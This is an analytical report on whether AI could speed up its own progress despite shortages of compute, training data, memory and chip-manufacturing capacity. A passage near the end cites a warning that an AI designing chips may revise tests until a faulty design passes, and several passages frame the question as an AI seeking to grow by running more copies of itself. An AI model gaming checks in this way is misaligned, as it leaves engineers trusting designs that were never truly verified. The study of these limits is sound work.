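Work on algorithms may also depend on getting more chips. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that some algorithms help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. In his invented example, a company trains a new model with three times as much computation as its old one. Its new algorithms are 3.3 times as efficient as the old ones, so they need about a third of the computation for the same result. Without the increase in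 computation, they would be only 2.5 times as efficient.

Davidson thinks the real effect is probably small, because companies probably measure their progress every few months, and the size of training runs changes little in that time. He was less sure two months earlier, when he wrote in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) that holding training compute constant might halve the rate of progress, which could plausibly prevent a rapid acceleration through software alone. He wants AI companies to publish the measurements that would settle the question.

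Data could run short before chips do. Today's AI learned current research methods from millions of human-written posts and a great deal of human-written code. If an AI invented a new method, no such material would exist for it, and a few papers by the AI itself would not be enough to train a system that needs many examples. The AI would also have to create training material better than anything human experts can provide. That takes a lot of computation, so a shortage of data could turn into a shortage of chips.

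Forethought concludes that these problems would slow each step but not stop progress from accelerating, because they would delay every step by a similar amount. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, gives data more weight. He told Transformer that AI needs data to master research on new models. His objection is mainly about how AI would become a superintelligent researcher. An AI that had already reached that level might learn a new method from a few examples, as people do, and would then need much less data.

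Technology companies' spending points towards physical inputs. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft expect to make about $760 billion in capital investments this year, according to *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (2026), an opinion article in The Korea Times. The article compares AI with the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb. The Los Alamos laboratory, where many of the leading physicists worked, accounted for only 4% of the project's cost, while the plants that produced uranium and plutonium accounted for 80%.

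The comparison shows that scientific work can be a small part of a project's cost, but it doesn't show where extra thinking would help most. Companies already know how to turn money into data centres, and they often have to wait for equipment or power. An AI could shorten that wait only by finding a better way to make or use what is scarce. A good idea for an algorithm, however, can be useful as soon as someone has tested it. News India Times' *The AI Folks Don't Seem to Understand Intelligence*, a longer version of the same article, likewise argues that people use intelligence first where feedback is fastest and clearest, so the problems that remain are ones where intelligence is worth less.

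The size of the physical budget is also a reason to have AI work on it. Saving 1% of $760 billion would free $7.6 billion for more chips, power or algorithm research. An AI could look for such savings in the purchasing and layout of data centres that companies are already building, without waiting for a new factory.

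## How much could better algorithms gain from the same chips?

A company can raise its effective compute without buying more chips by improving the software that runs on the ones it has. How fast an AI could do this depends partly on how quickly it can tell whether a change has worked. It could try thousands of changes a week if each test took a minute, but only a few a year if each test meant training a large model.

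| Part of the software | What an AI could change | How easily it could check a gain |
|---|---|---|
| Low-level chip code | The order in which a chip fetches numbers and does arithmetic | Easily: time the program and compare its output with the old one's |
| Training method | How training adjusts the parameters, and how it divides computation between a bigger model and more data | Fairly easily in small models, but the result may not hold for large ones |
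| Architecture | The model's internal design | With difficulty: a design may show its full value only in a large training run |
| Training data | The text, code and solved problems that the model learns from | With difficulty: train a model on the new data and test it on many kinds of task |
| Post-training | Practice and feedback after the main training run | Easily if software can score the answers, with difficulty if only an expert can |
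| Tools around the model | Its instructions, its access to other programs and the way it combines several attempts | Easily for tasks with clear answers: run the same model with and without the change |

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with improvements that take few resources to check, such as faster inference and better ways of getting a finished model to use the abilities it already has. They expect less help with architectures, which take more resources to check.

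Faster inference also helps research. If a company runs AI researchers on 1,000 chips and a better program lets each chip run twice as many, the company can double the number of researchers, or keep the same number and use 500 of the chips for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues treat this as a separate feedback loop, which could make progress accelerate even if better training methods alone could not.

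### What AI has already improved

Google DeepMind introduced AlphaEvolve in May 2025. In this system, a language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. It needs a problem that software can score, and Google DeepMind used it on several of these, including chip code, the training of its Gemini models and the scheduling of work in its data centres. AlphaEvolve's discoveries cut the time needed to train a language model by 1%, according to Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*

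A 1% saving is valuable to a company with very large training runs, but it is small compared with the usual pace of progress. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, it rises by 1% about every three days.

Anthropic reports a much larger gain from one of its tests, in which Claude has to make a program that trains an AI model run faster. The speed-up it achieved rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026.

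The result doesn't mean that Claude could make Anthropic's own training 52 times faster. With the same arithmetic on the same machine, a program can become 52 times faster only if it originally used less than 2% of the machine's capacity. Engineers have already tuned the programs that AI companies use for their largest training runs. In the illustrative data centre, where the running chips are busy 40% of the time, perfect chip code would give a 2.5-fold gain. The test also sets the problem in advance, so it provides little evidence of whether Claude can decide what to work on. A faster program also doesn't by itself produce a more capable model.

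Programs that people have already worked hard to improve are a better test. Human contributors compete to speed up NanoGPT, a program for training a small language model, and the research organisation METR had AI agents try to do the same. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents found some improvements cheaply but had almost stopped making progress by the time the run had cost a few thousand dollars. Interviews with the human contributors suggested that each further 1% gain in speed took about $2,500 of human work. The comparison is rough because the agents' results came from a single run.

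The plateau reflects the agents' limits more than the program's, since people could still find improvements. Cunningham and colleagues compare the agents to apple pickers who quickly take the fruit that is easy to reach. Models were similarly uneven in tests by AI companies. They generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem, but they solved few of the complex debugging problems. A superintelligent AI would presumably find more of the difficult improvements, but there would still be a limit to how much the program could be improved.

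### Low ceilings and growth spurts

Chip code that already runs at 50% efficiency can at most double in speed, whoever rewrites it. Other algorithms have improved by orders of magnitude and may still improve a lot. An AI that concentrates on the code it can check most easily may therefore make rapid progress at first but gain little overall.

Progress can also stall because AI improves only one part of the process. Cunningham and colleagues use an example with two necessary steps whose computing costs add up:

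**1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂**

A is overall algorithmic efficiency, and A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two steps. If AI improves only A₂, A rises towards A₁ but can never exceed it.

Suppose that making a new model takes 100 units of computation, 10 to produce training data and 90 to train the model, and that AI can make only the training more efficient. The first doubling of training efficiency takes four months. Each later doubling takes 30% less time than the one before, because the AI gets better at the work.

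| Doubling of training efficiency | Time taken (months) | Computation needed afterwards | Growth in overall efficiency per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.0 | 55 | 16% |
| Second | 2.8 | 32.5 | 21% |
| Third | 2.0 | 21 | 24% |
| Fourth | 1.4 | 16 | 25% |
| Fifth | 1.0 | 13 | 23% |
| Sixth | 0.7 | 11 | 19% |

Cunningham and colleagues call such an episode a growth spurt. For the first ten months it looks like the start of an intelligence explosion, and the training step keeps improving faster and faster. But data production's share of the computation rises from 10% at the start to 88% after the sixth doubling. Amdahl's law limits the overall efficiency gain to tenfold, just as it limits the gain from faster coding. The growth rate at nine months gives no sign that the spurt is about to end.

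Growth would pick up again if the AI learned to make training data more efficiently. A superintelligent AI should by definition be able to work on both steps, so the second kind of stall mainly affects today's uneven systems. If better algorithms can gain only a little from the same chips, greater intelligence would not change that limit.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

Past gains give some idea of what to expect. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that training language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace this gain to particular inventions.

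The researchers began with a small Transformer, the type of architecture behind today's language models. They replaced one modern component at a time with an older version and measured how much more computation the model needed to predict text equally well. Most replacements less than doubled the computation needed, and some made almost no difference.

The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate measurements gives a combined gain of 21.7 times over an LSTM, the older architecture that Transformers replaced, but the measured gain from all the changes together was 7.9 times. Multiplying a list of possible future improvements, as Davidson and Houlden do in their comparison with the brain, will probably overstate the combined gain to some extent for the same reason.

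Most of the remaining progress that Gundlach and colleagues could explain came from two changes that become more valuable as training runs grow. One was the switch from the LSTM to the Transformer. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation as the Transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a better level. If the trend continues up to the size of training runs in 2017, the factor is about 77.

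The other change was the Chinchilla rule, which calls for training a model of a given size on more text than the 2020 rule by Kaplan and colleagues that it replaced. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the new rule had produced a 3.7-fold gain by 2023. They can account for a 3,360-fold gain in total, and these two changes make up 88% of it, measured in orders of magnitude.

These figures depend on a long extrapolation, because the largest model in the experiments had only 29 million parameters, far fewer than a commercial system. Gundlach and colleagues also assume that developers followed first one rule and then the other, although nobody knows what many of them did. Even the 3,360 figure is well short of 22,000.

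If the finding is roughly right, some of the progress that seemed to come from a steady flow of inventions came from a few inventions whose benefits grew as companies bought more chips. The computation used to train notable models grew by a factor of about 4.1 a year. With a fixed stock of chips, those benefits would stop growing.

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the danger with a deliberately extreme formula, in which T is training compute:

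**Capability = min(A, T) × T**

If T is 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Raising A from 10 to 1,000 leaves capability at 100, because the training runs are too small to benefit from the better algorithms.

They also give a reason to doubt that this would hold in the future. Researchers had a strong incentive to find algorithms that suited large training runs, because they expected larger runs every year. An AI with a fixed number of chips would have reason to look for algorithms that make better use of the runs those chips allow, as university laboratories already do to some extent. Nobody knows how many such algorithms exist, because the companies with the most researchers have had little need to look for them.

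A fixed stock of chips can also be very large, so a leading company that found another architecture as good as the Transformer could use it at full scale the same day. The difficulty would be finding one with small experiments. Such experiments would have been enough to identify the Transformer, which beat the LSTM even in tiny models. They might not have been enough to identify the Chinchilla rule, because it gives almost the same efficiency as Kaplan's rule at the sizes Kaplan and colleagues tested. Later researchers concluded that those small sizes were part of the reason Kaplan's rule was wrong.

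### Can better thinking replace experiments?

Bob McGrew thinks that AI research is short of chips for experiments, not researchers. He objects to a calculation, popular in Silicon Valley, that automating 50% of AI researchers' work would make progress twice as fast, automating 90% ten times as fast, and automating 99% a hundred times as fast. The calculation is correct only if human work is the only part of research that takes time.

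InternetUA reports that McGrew, in his *No Priors* podcast interview, estimated that AI companies use their chips about 35% as well as they could for making discoveries. The estimate covers which experiments they choose as well as how they run them, so it differs from the share of time that chips are busy. Fully automated research might raise the figure to 90%, making research about 2.6 times as productive. McGrew compares that gain to the step from OpenAI's GPT-4o to reasoning models such as o3. Going from 90% to 99% would add only another 10%. He expects progress to follow an S-curve, rising rapidly and then levelling off when developers run short of physical computing capacity again.

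McGrew describes the gain as a single jump, but a laboratory that gets 2.6 times as many discoveries from its chips this year could keep up that rate next year, as long as discoveries don't become harder to make. Progress would then be faster than today even if it didn't keep accelerating. His upper limit, 100% of what is possible now, might also rise if an AI thought of a kind of experiment that no human researcher would have tried.

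Whitfill and Wu looked for evidence in how companies spend money. If researchers become more expensive relative to chips, a company that can replace one with the other will buy more chips per researcher. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how strongly the ratio of chips to researchers responds to that change in relative price. A value above 1 means that compute and labour are substitutes, a value below 1 means that they are complements, and at 0 neither can replace the other. σ is related to the ρ in the formula for research speed by σ = 1/(1 − ρ), so Epoch's ρ of −0.4 corresponds to a σ of about 0.7.

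They collected figures on staff, wages, computing and chip prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. This gave them 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They then fitted two models:

| What research needs besides labour | Estimated σ | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Computation of any kind | 2.58 | Labour can easily replace it |
| Experiments nearly as large as the biggest training runs | −0.10 | Labour can't replace them |

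A negative σ is impossible in their model, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The two answers come from the same history. As computation became much cheaper, wages took up a shrinking share of companies' spending, which suggests that companies were replacing labour with computation. But the largest training runs grew so quickly that the price of a full-sized experiment rose faster than wages. If computation is measured in full-sized experiments, companies were spending a growing share of their money on the input whose price was rising faster, as they would if they had no good replacement for it.

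Whitfill and Wu don't claim to know which model is right. Their data on research compute is also weak. They took a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. If the ratio was wrong by the same amount throughout, σ would not change, but an error that shifted over time could change it, and the second model is especially sensitive to such shifts. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate from Epoch for OpenAI in 2024, that 90% of its research and development compute went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs.

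The study also concerns human researchers and treats them all as equally good. In the second model, a company that can predict the result of a full-sized experiment from one a thousandth of the size can run a thousand times as many useful tests. Whitfill and Wu assume that the ability to make such predictions stays constant. A superintelligent AI might be much better at making them, and could then get far more out of the same chips even if Whitfill and Wu are right that thinking cannot replace experiments. The Kaplan rule shows how badly good human researchers can go wrong when they predict from small models.

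Companies could answer more of this question than outsiders can. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill propose giving research teams randomly chosen computing budgets. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper method, asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.

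### Would a shortage of data stop the process?

Some of the progress that researchers attribute to algorithms may come from better training data, as Tom Davidson accepts in Forethought's reply to the data objection. This matters because people have supplied much of that data. For example, OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models for its AI to learn from. Once AI is better than the best bankers, they can no longer show it how to improve.

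Davidson doesn't expect the amount of data to seriously limit research into algorithms. More efficient training needs less data for the same result, and a laboratory can use the same data in every experiment. He is more concerned about the need for better examples than people can provide, and for material on techniques that AI has invented.

Davidson thinks AI could produce both. Setting a hard problem and checking the answer is often easier than solving it, so an AI can learn from problems it could not solve reliably before. It can also think for a long time to produce one excellent solution, then train a later model to reach that standard quickly. He would be surprised if data shortages more than doubled the length of a software-driven intelligence explosion, but he thinks they could significantly delay the point at which AI can do AI research by itself.

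Tom Reed doubts that better learning methods can solve the problem, because much of the necessary data doesn't exist. Researchers learn to judge which ideas to pursue, coordinate dozens of projects and keep enormous computing clusters running, and much of what they know isn't written down. As Transformer reports, Reed imagines every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wearing a camera and explaining their work aloud. He thinks collecting enough recordings would take months, the first attempt to learn from them would fail, and such delays would add up to several years.

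Peter McIntyre already sees a version of this at his company, Trajectory Labs, which builds practice environments for AI developers. Some of these train models to resist hidden malicious instructions. Building those requires people who are skilled at attacking AI systems, and the number available to hire is limited. He warns that anyone who tries to go too fast will "just produce slop".

Reed's example is more convincing for chipmaking than for algorithms. An AI company doesn't need TSMC's cooperation to improve its own software, and it can study its own researchers and computing clusters as closely as it likes. The shortage of experts that McIntyre describes matters only while AI still depends on them.

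Davidson's claim that progress would still accelerate depends on the data shortage lengthening each step by about the same proportion. For example, three successive improvements might take 12, 8 and 5.3 months with plentiful data. If the shortage makes each take 50% longer, they take 18, 12 and 8 months, and progress still speeds up. But if good data becomes harder to make as AI moves further beyond human knowledge, the steps might take 50%, 100% and 200% longer, or 18, 16 and 16 months, and the acceleration would almost disappear. Davidson gives reasons to expect the proportion to stay steady, but there are no measurements from AI beyond human level to test them.

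Transformer reports some guesses that making data already takes about 20% of AI companies' computing. If a company with a fixed number of chips had to raise that share to 40%, it would have a quarter less computing for everything else, including experiments, which McGrew thinks are already too few.

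## Could it get round the shortage of memory?

Better software can sometimes make up for missing hardware. Memory is a good test of how far this goes, because it is scarce now and a chip needs memory that is both fast and large enough to hold the model.

Suppose a model has 70 billion parameters and each takes up one byte. To write a reply, it has to read all 70 gigabytes (GB) from memory for each word-piece, or fragment of text. If the memory delivers 3.35 terabytes a second, the model can write about 48 word-pieces a second for a single user. Each word-piece takes about 140 billion operations, because each parameter needs a multiplication and an addition. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second could therefore compute about 7,000 word-pieces a second if it didn't have to wait for memory.

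Serving many users at once reduces how much the chip must read from memory for each user, because it fetches each parameter once and uses it for everyone's next word-piece. About 150 users could keep the chip's arithmetic units fully busy if it had to read only the parameters.

However, the chip also has to read the stored context of each conversation, called the KV cache. It holds intermediate results for every word-piece so far, so that the model doesn't have to compute them again. If these results take up 0.3 megabytes per word-piece, a conversation of 10,000 word-pieces needs 3 GB. A chip with 80 GB of memory has 10 GB left after loading the model, which is enough for three such conversations.

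The chip's total output is then:

**Word-pieces per second = n × B / (M + n × C)**

Here n is the number of conversations, B is the speed of the memory in bytes per second, M is the size of the model and C is the size of each stored context. As n grows, the output approaches B/C. For 3 GB conversations, that ceiling is about 1,100 word-pieces a second, well short of 7,000, and extra memory capacity cannot raise it. For conversations of only 1,000 word-pieces, B/C is about 11,000, so the arithmetic would be the limit if the memory could hold enough of them.

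An AI that works for hours on a research problem strains memory much as the long conversation does. Ma and Patterson (2026) note in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* that reasoning models add to the strain by writing long sequences of "thoughts" before they answer. Memory has also sped up far less than arithmetic, which makes the strain worse. Between 2012 and 2022, the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's graphics chips rose 80-fold on one measure, but their memory speed rose only 17-fold.

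The table applies the formula to conversations of 10,000 word-pieces and ignores delays between chips.

| Change | Conversations per chip | Word-pieces per second per chip |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 130 |
| Arithmetic twice as fast | 3 | 130 |
| Memory twice as fast | 3 | 250 |
| Half as many bits per parameter | 15 | 630 |
| Stored context 4.5 times smaller | 15 | 630 |
| Eight chips share one copy of the model | 24 | 990 |
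| The last three changes together | 113 | 4,700 |

The last three changes are software, and together they raise output about 37-fold. An AI could not expect that much in practice, because operators already serve users in batches and divide large models among several chips. If eight chips already share a model, the other two changes would raise output 4.8-fold. Delays also limit output, because the chips have to exchange results for every word-piece. *LIMINAL* (2025), a study of the limits on generation speed, lists this delay among the main bottlenecks, along with memory.

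### Supply in late 2026

High-bandwidth memory is a form of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. Its three makers are SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. In the first quarter of 2026, SK Hynix had 58% of the revenue and the other two had 21% each, according to Counterpoint Research figures in 聯合新聞網's *記憶體缺貨到2030年！SK海力士擴產不怕變過剩 揭「這次不一樣」*, a Taiwanese news report.

Paying more doesn't produce much more memory in the short run. Worldwide DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 369% higher than a year earlier, while shipments rose only about 4%, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369% year-over-year surge*. A gigabit of DRAM, which once sold for 20 to 30 cents, now costs about $2. The price of HBM4, the newest generation of high-bandwidth memory, is heading towards $4 a gigabit, and at that price the 80 GB in the example would cost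 about $2,560. Shipments of phones and personal computers have fallen by about 20%.

The market researcher TrendForce estimated in August that memory would take up 47% of the capital spending of the major cloud companies in 2026 and 68% in 2027. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) also forecasts that their total spending will rise by 50% in 2027. The companies would then have about 9% less to spend on everything else, including processors, buildings and power, than in 2026.

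Forecasts of when the shortage will end differ by years. SK Hynix's chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, said in August that it would last until the end of 2030, according to Asianet Newsable's *SK hynix open to more US investment, sees chip shortage until 2030*, and the company repeated the forecast in October. Reports also differ on how much SK Hynix has already sold. Ganglani (2026), in *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*, reports long-term agreements for more than half of its capacity in 2027 and 2028, while Khaleej Times' *Samsung sees AI chip shortage worsening, keeps investors in suspense on returns* (2026) reports that SK Hynix's DRAM and high-bandwidth memory are sold out through 2029. Samsung has sold all its high-bandwidth memory for 2027 and expects a tight market through 2028.

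TrendForce expects DRAM prices to level off in the second half of 2027 and fall in 2028, partly because new factories will open by then. Tom's Hardware's *Memory shortage could ease years earlier than RAM makers claim* also reports that Jason Chen, who runs the computer maker Acer, accuses memory companies of exaggerating the shortage to protect their profits. They have a motive, since customers who fear a long shortage sign long contracts. But TrendForce's forecast is for conventional DRAM. It still expects HBM4 to sell for $3 to $5.50 a gigabit in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). Orders are better evidence than forecasts, so high-bandwidth memory will very probably stay scarce through 2027. A shortage that lasts until 2030 is much less certain.

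### Software that needs less memory

The simplest way to save memory is to use fewer bits for each parameter. Storing each parameter in four bits instead of eight halves the memory the model needs. In the example, that frees 35 GB on the chip, an amount of memory that would cost about $1,120 at $4 a gigabit. An operator can do this to a finished model, but the rounding errors grow with each cut, and three halvings leave only one of the eight bits.

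Compressing the stored context is a separate way to save memory. *TurboQuant* (Zandieh, Daliri and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google method for compressing the long lists of numbers that make up the context, which normally take 16 bits per number. Rounding each number to one of eight levels would take only three bits, but levels that suit one list may suit another badly. TurboQuant therefore first applies a random rotation, which mixes the numbers in a list so that they follow nearly the same bell curve whatever the list contained. One set of levels, fixed in advance, then suits every list. Rounding also biases the comparisons the model makes between lists, and a version of the method uses one bit per number to correct this.

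Compressing the stored context to 3.5 bits per number made it about 4.5 times smaller and left an 8-billion-parameter model's average score on a set of long-text tasks unchanged at 50.06. At 2.5 bits, the score fell to 49.44. Tests on such small models are weak evidence about frontier systems. An older method, KIVI, already matched the uncompressed score at five bits, so for an operator who used it, switching to the newer method at 3.5 bits would make the stored context only 1.4 times smaller.

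Zandieh and colleagues also prove that, for the hardest possible data, TurboQuant's average squared error is at most about 2.7 times the minimum that any method could achieve. Each extra bit per number cuts that minimum to a quarter, so a perfect method could save at most about 0.7 bits per number at the same error. Going from 3.5 bits to 2.8 would shrink the stored context by only 20%. Even a superintelligent AI couldn't beat this limit on the hardest data, but real conversations contain patterns that a cleverer method might exploit, and a model may not need all of its stored context.

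An AI could also store less. *PolyKV* (2026) uses TurboQuant in a pool of compressed context that several AI agents share. If ten agents work from the same document of 10,000 word-pieces, they can share one 3 GB copy instead of keeping ten copies totalling 30 GB, even before compression. This would suit an AI that runs many copies of itself on the same program or research paper.

Changing the architecture is slower, because it requires training a new model, and it does not always save memory. In a mixture-of-experts model, each word-piece passes through only a few of many sub-networks, called experts, of which DeepSeek-V3 has 256. Producing one user's reply therefore requires reading less from memory, but the memory still has to hold every expert, and a large group of users will together need most of the experts. Ma and Patterson therefore count this design among the trends that make the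 memory problem worse.

Diffusion models, which draft a whole passage at once and then refine it in several rounds, mainly need more arithmetic. That could be a good trade on a chip whose arithmetic units are mostly idle, as long as the text is equally good.

Human researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and New York University devised TurboQuant, but AI has contributed to related work, such as the chip code that AlphaEvolve improved. Compression looks well suited to that kind of automated search, because a program can measure both the space saved and the damage to the answers. The tests can also need little hardware. Zandieh and colleagues ran all of theirs on a single graphics chip, so an AI with thousands of chips could try a great many variations in a week.

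### New kinds of memory

New devices could provide far more memory, but someone has to manufacture them. High-bandwidth flash, which the storage company SanDisk first proposed, stacks the kind of memory that solid-state drives use. Ma and Patterson estimate that one stack could hold 512 GB, compared with 48 GB for a stack of HBM4, and deliver data at the same speed. But flash takes much longer to begin each read and wears out after too many writes. It could therefore hold the parameters, which do not change during inference, but not the context of a live conversation. Moving the 70 GB model to flash would leave all 80 GB of the chip's faster memory for context, enough for 26 conversations instead of three.

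Flash won't relieve the shortage if it is scarce too, and TrendForce counts it as part of the memory that takes up so much of the cloud companies' budgets. Designers could instead put processors under or next to the memory. Ma and Patterson estimate that building processors into the base of a high-bandwidth stack would cut power use to between a half and a third, but would not make the memory faster. Custom designs could also increase the speed, but stacked chips are harder to cool than chips placed side by side.

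An AI could help design such devices and still be unable to supply them soon. SK Hynix broke ground in August on a plant in Indiana that will package high-bandwidth memory, and expects to start production there in the third quarter of 2029. Moving to better memory can even reduce the supply. Samsung told investors that its next generations of memory need larger chips and more layers of wiring, which limits how many it can make, according to *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상"* (권, 2026), a Korean report of its earnings call.

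Software can ease this shortage indirectly. If a model needs half as much memory, manufacturers could put half as much on each chip and equip twice as many chips from the same supply. They would still have to join the memory to the processors. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, says a lack of capacity for this step has repeatedly held back production. It also says reading from DRAM takes roughly 100 times as much energy as reading from memory on the processor itself. A program that reads less from DRAM therefore also saves electricity.

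### Would savings end the shortage?

In March 2026 Google announced that TurboQuant cut the memory needed for stored context to a sixth, and shares in Samsung and SK Hynix fell, as South China Morning Post's *Google’s TurboQuant AI advance dents memory-chip stocks* (2026) reports. Investors feared that AI companies would buy less memory. Even if usage had stayed the same, demand would have fallen only slightly, because the method does not shrink the model. In the 80 GB example, the model and three conversations take up 79 GB, and cutting the context to a sixth saves only 7.5 GB.

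Usage may also change. Analysts at Morgan Stanley, JPMorgan and Citigroup pointed to the Jevons paradox, the idea that using a resource more efficiently can increase total consumption, according to Channelchek's *Google’s Memory Efficiency Breakthrough Sends Chip Stocks Tumbling*. If each task needs half the memory, total demand rises only if people run more than twice as many tasks. Demand for memory kept rising after March, but it was already rising quickly, so this doesn't show that TurboQuant contributed.

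An AI trying to grow would still benefit from methods that save memory, even if total demand rose and memory remained just as scarce. It could use the memory it saved to run more copies of itself and get more research done. But if other companies used the same methods, their growing demand could hurt the AI by raising the price of the memory it still had to buy.

Ben Pouladian, an investor who owns shares in chip and power companies, expects physical limits to persist for several years because demand has grown faster than efficiency. He accepts that software gains could prove him wrong, and cites an industry test in which better software got 2.7 times as much work out of the same chips. Memory savings can increase output only until the chips' arithmetic speed becomes the limit. With all three software changes in the example, each chip produces 4,700 word-pieces a second, about two-thirds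 of what its arithmetic speed allows. Removing the memory limit completely would increase output by only another 50%. After that, the AI would need faster processors, more of them, or a model that does less arithmetic.

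## Could it design and make better chips?

An AI that wanted faster processors could design a new chip for existing factories, invent a better manufacturing process, or build more factories. According to HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip*, designing a high-performance chip usually takes two to three years from concept to tape-out, when the designers send the finished layout to the factory. Forethought estimates that fitting a new technology into existing factories would take months, not counting the research behind it, and that building a factory would take years. Even SK Hynix's packaging plant in Indiana should take about three years to build.

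Design is the natural place for an AI to start, because nearly all the work before a chip design goes to the factory happens on computers. AI has been doing some of this work for years.

### The AlphaChip dispute

A processor contains large blocks called macros, such as banks of memory, and designers must decide where to put each one. A poor arrangement makes the wires longer, so the chip runs slower and uses more power. In 2020 Google researchers described a program that learned to arrange the blocks by trial and error, much as AlphaZero learned chess. It places one component at a time on an empty grid, then gets a score for the finished layout based on the length of the wires and how crowded the chip is. They claimed in *Nature* in 2021 that the program took under six hours to produce layouts "superior or comparable to those produced by humans" in power, performance and area.

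Google later named the program AlphaChip. According to Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design*, it trains on blocks from older chips before laying out new ones, and Google has used its layouts in three generations of its own AI chip, the TPU.

The first challenge came from a 2022 study inside Google, which claimed that simulated annealing, a much older method, did better. Simulated annealing makes random changes to a layout, keeps those that help, and accepts fewer of those that hurt as it goes on. *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023) reached a similar conclusion with an open-source reconstruction. *Nature* attached a warning to the original paper that September and removed the warning a year later, when it published an addendum from the Google team.

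In *That Chip Has Sailed*, Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) replied that the critics had not run the method properly. They said the critics did not pre-train it on older chips, used a twentieth as many programs to collect experience and half as many GPUs, stopped training too early, and tested it on designs unlike modern chips.

Cheng and colleagues then repeated the tests with these objections in mind. In *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023, since revised), they started from the trained version that Google released in 2024, ran about ten times as many experience collectors, doubled the recommended amount of training and added more modern designs. They used a commercial design tool to estimate the power, performance and area of the wired-up layouts. Simulated annealing and human experts still beat AlphaChip, with much less computing.

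That answers most, but not all, of Google's objections. As of November 2025, Google had not released all the data and code behind its original claims, so outsiders could not check them directly. The computer scientist Patrick Madden told Communications of the ACM that Google could settle the matter by running the public tests itself. Both sides have had commercial interests. According to DatacenterDynamics' *Google DeepMind publishes paper refuting criticism of AI chip design platform AlphaChip*, Igor Markov, another critic, worked for Synopsys, a competitor that sells chip-design software. Two of AlphaChip's creators have since founded a company based on that work.

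AlphaChip's layouts are used in working chips, but the public evidence doesn't show that older software would have done worse. Even by Google's account, AlphaChip saves only weeks or months on a much longer project. Saving three months out of thirty makes the project only 1.1 times as fast.

### Language models that write hardware code

Language models can help with more of the project, because engineers write most of a digital chip as code. The code describes what each circuit does at every tick of the chip's clock, and other software turns that code into a physical layout.

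The best-documented case is Jalapeño, OpenAI's first chip, which it designed with Broadcom for inference. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) puts the time from initial design to tape-out at nine months and credits AI with part of the speed. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, count about 16 months because they start from when OpenAI began hiring the team. They accept that AI helped, but also point to a lot of money, pragmatic choices and a very able team. Nobody has published an estimate of how long the same team would have taken without AI.

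The gains in the circuits are easier to quantify. OpenAI estimates that changes proposed by its models cut the area of the logic cells by about 13% in the chip's vector unit and 10% in its matrix unit, while Shan and colleagues report OpenAI's figure for the vector unit as 8%. These circuits are in working chips. Making a unit 10% smaller leaves room for 11% more units of that kind, but extra units don't help a chip that is waiting for data from memory.

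The chip as a whole did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as Nvidia's Blackwell systems at peak output. OpenAI supplied those results, and Shan and colleagues watched some of the tests in its laboratory. Much of the advantage comes from how the chip moves data, so the figure reflects a design made by people and AI together and doesn't isolate the AI's contribution.

OpenAI has also worked with AMD, a chipmaker with decades of experience. OpenAI reports improvements of up to 14% in power, performance or area on parts of AMD's main graphics chip that engineers had already heavily optimised. AMD has included some of the changes in a design it sent for manufacturing. OpenAI describes this as roughly a year of progress in less than five months, which would be at least 2.4 times the usual pace for that part of the work.

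In a third set of tests, OpenAI asked successive models to speed up two small open-source processors, and its newest model did best on both. All the models scored higher when they designed a processor from written requirements than when they improved the existing one, but this is less impressive because a model starting afresh could leave out features that the test did not need. Nobody manufactured these processors, and software estimated their clock speeds.

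AI is well suited to rewriting a circuit to do the same thing in less space, because a program can check that the old and new versions behave identically. But a new chip has no old version to compare it with. Wang (2026) warns in *Between Spark and Silicon* that an AI can misread a requirement and then write tests that confirm its mistake, or revise a test until a faulty design passes. A one-line change can also disrupt the timing of a large part of the chip.

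Chip designers already struggle to check their designs. In a 2024 industry survey that Wang cites, only 14% of chip projects produced a working chip on the first manufacturing run, and 75% ran late. These figures are rough, because a design-software company sponsored the survey and the engineers reported their own results. But they suggest why Synopsys's claim of up to a 50-fold speed-up in one part of the work doesn't mean that chips would be delivered 50 times faster.

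### Can a company design a chip in a week?

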